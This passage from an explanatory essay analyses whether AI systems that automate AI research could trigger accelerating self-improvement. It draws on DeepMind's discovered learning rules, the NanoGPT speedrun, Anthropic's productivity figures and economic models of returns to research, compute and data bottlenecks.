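| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN, whose original paper dates from the mid-2010s, outscored Disco103 on four of the six games. The bottom four are Atari games, which were used in discovering Disco103, so unfamiliarity can't explain its two losses there. The small agents and short training are more likely reasons. With only five agents per game and widely varying scores, this is weak evidence about which rule is better in general, but it suggests that a discovered rule can depend on the conditions of its discovery. No learner is best on all problems, so the choice of problems for the search is a source of inductive bias.

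Gaspard's main experiment tried to replace human-designed games with games generated from neural networks with random weights. He screened these for games in which learning helps and used 16 of them to find a new learning rule. The rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN beat it on all six of those shown in the table. His search used about 225 million steps of agent experience, whereas Disco57 needed roughly 34 billion to reach its best reported version, so the smaller budget may explain the gap. The process also still involved plenty of human choice, because he designed the family of random games and selected among them using a relative of DQN.

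### Agents that rewrite code

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches through programs. A language model proposes changes to some code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes its use on games with hidden information, such as poker. Algorithms for these games often track regret, meaning how much better another action would have done, and favour actions with high regret. AlphaEvolve found a variant called VAD-CFR, which discounts past experience according to how volatile that experience is. VAD-CFR beat leading human-designed methods.

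Both systems need a score that a computer can calculate with little processing, and a game provides one. For a language model's learning algorithm, the real score is how well a large model performs after a very expensive training run, so researchers test changes on small runs instead. Changes that help in small runs can stop helping at larger scale.

One such stand-in is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Its first 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent each. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each one per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made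 only small contributions so far.

Anthropic's internal test produces much larger numbers. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

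The two results are compatible because Anthropic's test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, whereas dozens of people had already worked on the NanoGPT code. Developers also heavily optimise the code for their largest models, so a 52-fold saving is unlikely there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, notes, for example, that software using a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

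Faster code performs the same training sooner or more cheaply, so it isn't a new learning principle either. With a scaling exponent of 0.10, even a true 52-fold saving would lower reducible loss by about a third, and it would leave the exponent, the floor and the amount of data the model needs unchanged. To remove design limits, the agents have to find changes more like the move from LSTMs to transformers, and architectures are expensive to test.

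### How much of the research AI does

AI systems can also speed up the search for better algorithms by doing ordinary work for researchers. Most of the published figures on this come from the systems' developers, and each measures something different.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
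| Staff's own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months |

Anthropic itself thinks that the figure of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, and that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. This spending shows how much researchers use the agents but provides little evidence of the results.

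Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and the company used its own models to rate how much of the research and development Claude had led. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work and finished it instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the whole job would be only 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

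The best evidence of AI doing research, rather than coding, is an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so learning algorithms found through small experiments may not work as well at full scale.

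Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It asked models for a better next step, and another Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared their answers with what the researcher did. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. Anthropic chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the staff. The company still thinks humans are better at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. It argues that this may not slow progress much, because ideas like the transformer come years apart and most progress between them is incremental.

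### The feedback loop

If better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI, progress could speed itself up. Whether it does depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Let A be software quality, measured as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that doubling A doubles their research effort. Suppose also that twice as many researchers working in parallel make progress twice as fast. Past research has built up A according to

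A = k · (total research so far)^r

where k is a constant and r is the return to research. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies A by 2^r. Turned round, the formula means that the research needed for the next doubling of A is proportional to A^(1/r). The AI systems do that research at a speed proportional to A, so the time it takes is proportional to A^(1/r − 1). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

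With r = 1.2, the factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. With r = 0.7, it is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35 per cent more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Return r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |

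Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest difference in r determines whether they take six years or half a century. If r stayed at 1.2, the model would imply infinitely many doublings in about nine years. No real system could do that, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model can't be used to predict when.

AI research could become fully automated and still slow down, as in the bottom row. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but an explosion follows only if r is high enough. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term with several meanings. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous progress or for growth that keeps accelerating.

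The present speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement will compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, like the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvements with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because developers keep buying chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

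### An estimate of the loop's strength

In reality, people still do much of the research, and doubling software quality need not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general condition for progress that accelerates without more chips or staff:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software quality on AI capability) > 1

In the worked example, the last two factors multiply to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate them using the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure of capability. They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. From the relationship between compute and index scores, they estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.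 Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, adopting Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, their productivity would have risen by about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), and the loop would have about 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

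This calculation is very rough, as its authors stress, and its result depends heavily on r. If software improved tenfold a year across all of training, as guessed in the review in Epoch AI's newsletter, r would be 2.1. The threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already sustain itself. If software improved 1.5-fold a year, as another estimate suggests for small training runs, the threshold would rise to about 40 per cent per point.

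The 9 per cent is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a gain of 2 would mean 4.4 per cent per point. Speeding up staff also raises total research effort by less than the speed-up itself, because research uses compute as well. However, the benefit of each extra point has probably been growing, which pushes the estimate up. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was useless to them.

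I would put most weight on that last trend.

 It means that a loop which is too weak in 2026 could become strong enough later, even if improvements get no easier to find.

### Experiments need compute

An AI system that thinks faster than human researchers still has to wait for its experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments.

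If research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experiments, doubling the AI labour while the number of experiments stays fixed raises research effort by only 41 per cent. With r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality would then take 26 per cent longer than the last, compared with 11 per cent less time in the simple model.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This is true for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but not for those that have to use as much compute as the largest models do, and some improvements may show up only at that scale. Economists have tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research, but the results were inconclusive.

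The objection becomes stronger if most gains from algorithms depend on scale, as the experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines the consequences, using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months as compute grew, but it would have halved only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the progress at that fixed scale came from the transformer.

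Forethought, a research organisation, generally expects AI to accelerate its own progress, but in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) it accepts that r would halve if algorithms improved half as fast with training compute held constant. It also accepts that this could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take 59 per cent longer than the last.

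Scale dependence can also support the opposite conclusion. If new algorithms become worth finding at each level of compute, the record at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find with much larger computers. If an intelligence explosion began after another large increase in compute, there might be many more improvements left to find. This is possible, but the argument relies on a guess about unknown algorithms rather than on evidence about past ones.

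Compute can also grow, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This second loop is slower because it depends on factories, power stations and planning approval. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether data would run out

Current algorithms need so many examples that collecting them for every job could take years. Forethought replies that an AI that is very good at AI research would first invent a learning algorithm that needs far less data. It adds that learning algorithms carry over to new problems much better than trained networks. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess is no use at Go.

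The second part of the reply is well supported, although Gaspard's results with Disco103 are a reason for some caution. The first part assumes that AI systems will discover a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as a person, which is the point in question. Nobody knows how hard such an algorithm is to find, and the AI systems would have to find it while they were still inefficient learners.

Forethought sees two things that could slow AI systems down as they improve their own learning algorithms. Models understand the transformer well partly because people have written so much about it. A new technique would come with no textbooks or old code, so models might understand their own inventions less well than the methods they replaced. Better data would also be harder to get. Once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply examples, it would have to produce better ones itself, for instance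 by thinking longer about each one.

Forethought argues that these handicaps would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because they apply about equally at every stage. If every doubling takes 50 per cent longer than expected, intervals of 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months become 18, 16 and 14.3 months, which still shrink. The argument holds as long as the handicap stays constant. With r = 1.2, however, a handicap that grew by just over 12 per cent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration, and there is no evidence yet on whether the handicap would grow.

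### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth assumptions much stronger than its supporters have justified. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

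The return on research was high despite that apparently steep decline. Over about four decades, transistor density doubled some 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which makes r about 5. If chips had done their own research, with effort proportional to their density, progress would have accelerated sharply. Because people did the research, growth stayed steady only because companies kept hiring. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough to bring r below the threshold, and estimates for AI software fall on both sides of it.

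Agents may also use up the easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence against acceleration, and the NanoGPT contest is consistent with it. AI could quickly improve the parts of training that take little compute to test, then stall on the others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the training compute. If agents make one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55 per cent of its original level. Further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50 per cent.

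Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, multiplying compute by a given factor adds a similar number of points each time. But if every extra point makes research a fixed percentage more productive, steady gains in points still produce exponential growth in research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on the size of that percentage, and propose randomised trials to measure how much more researchers get done with a more capable model.
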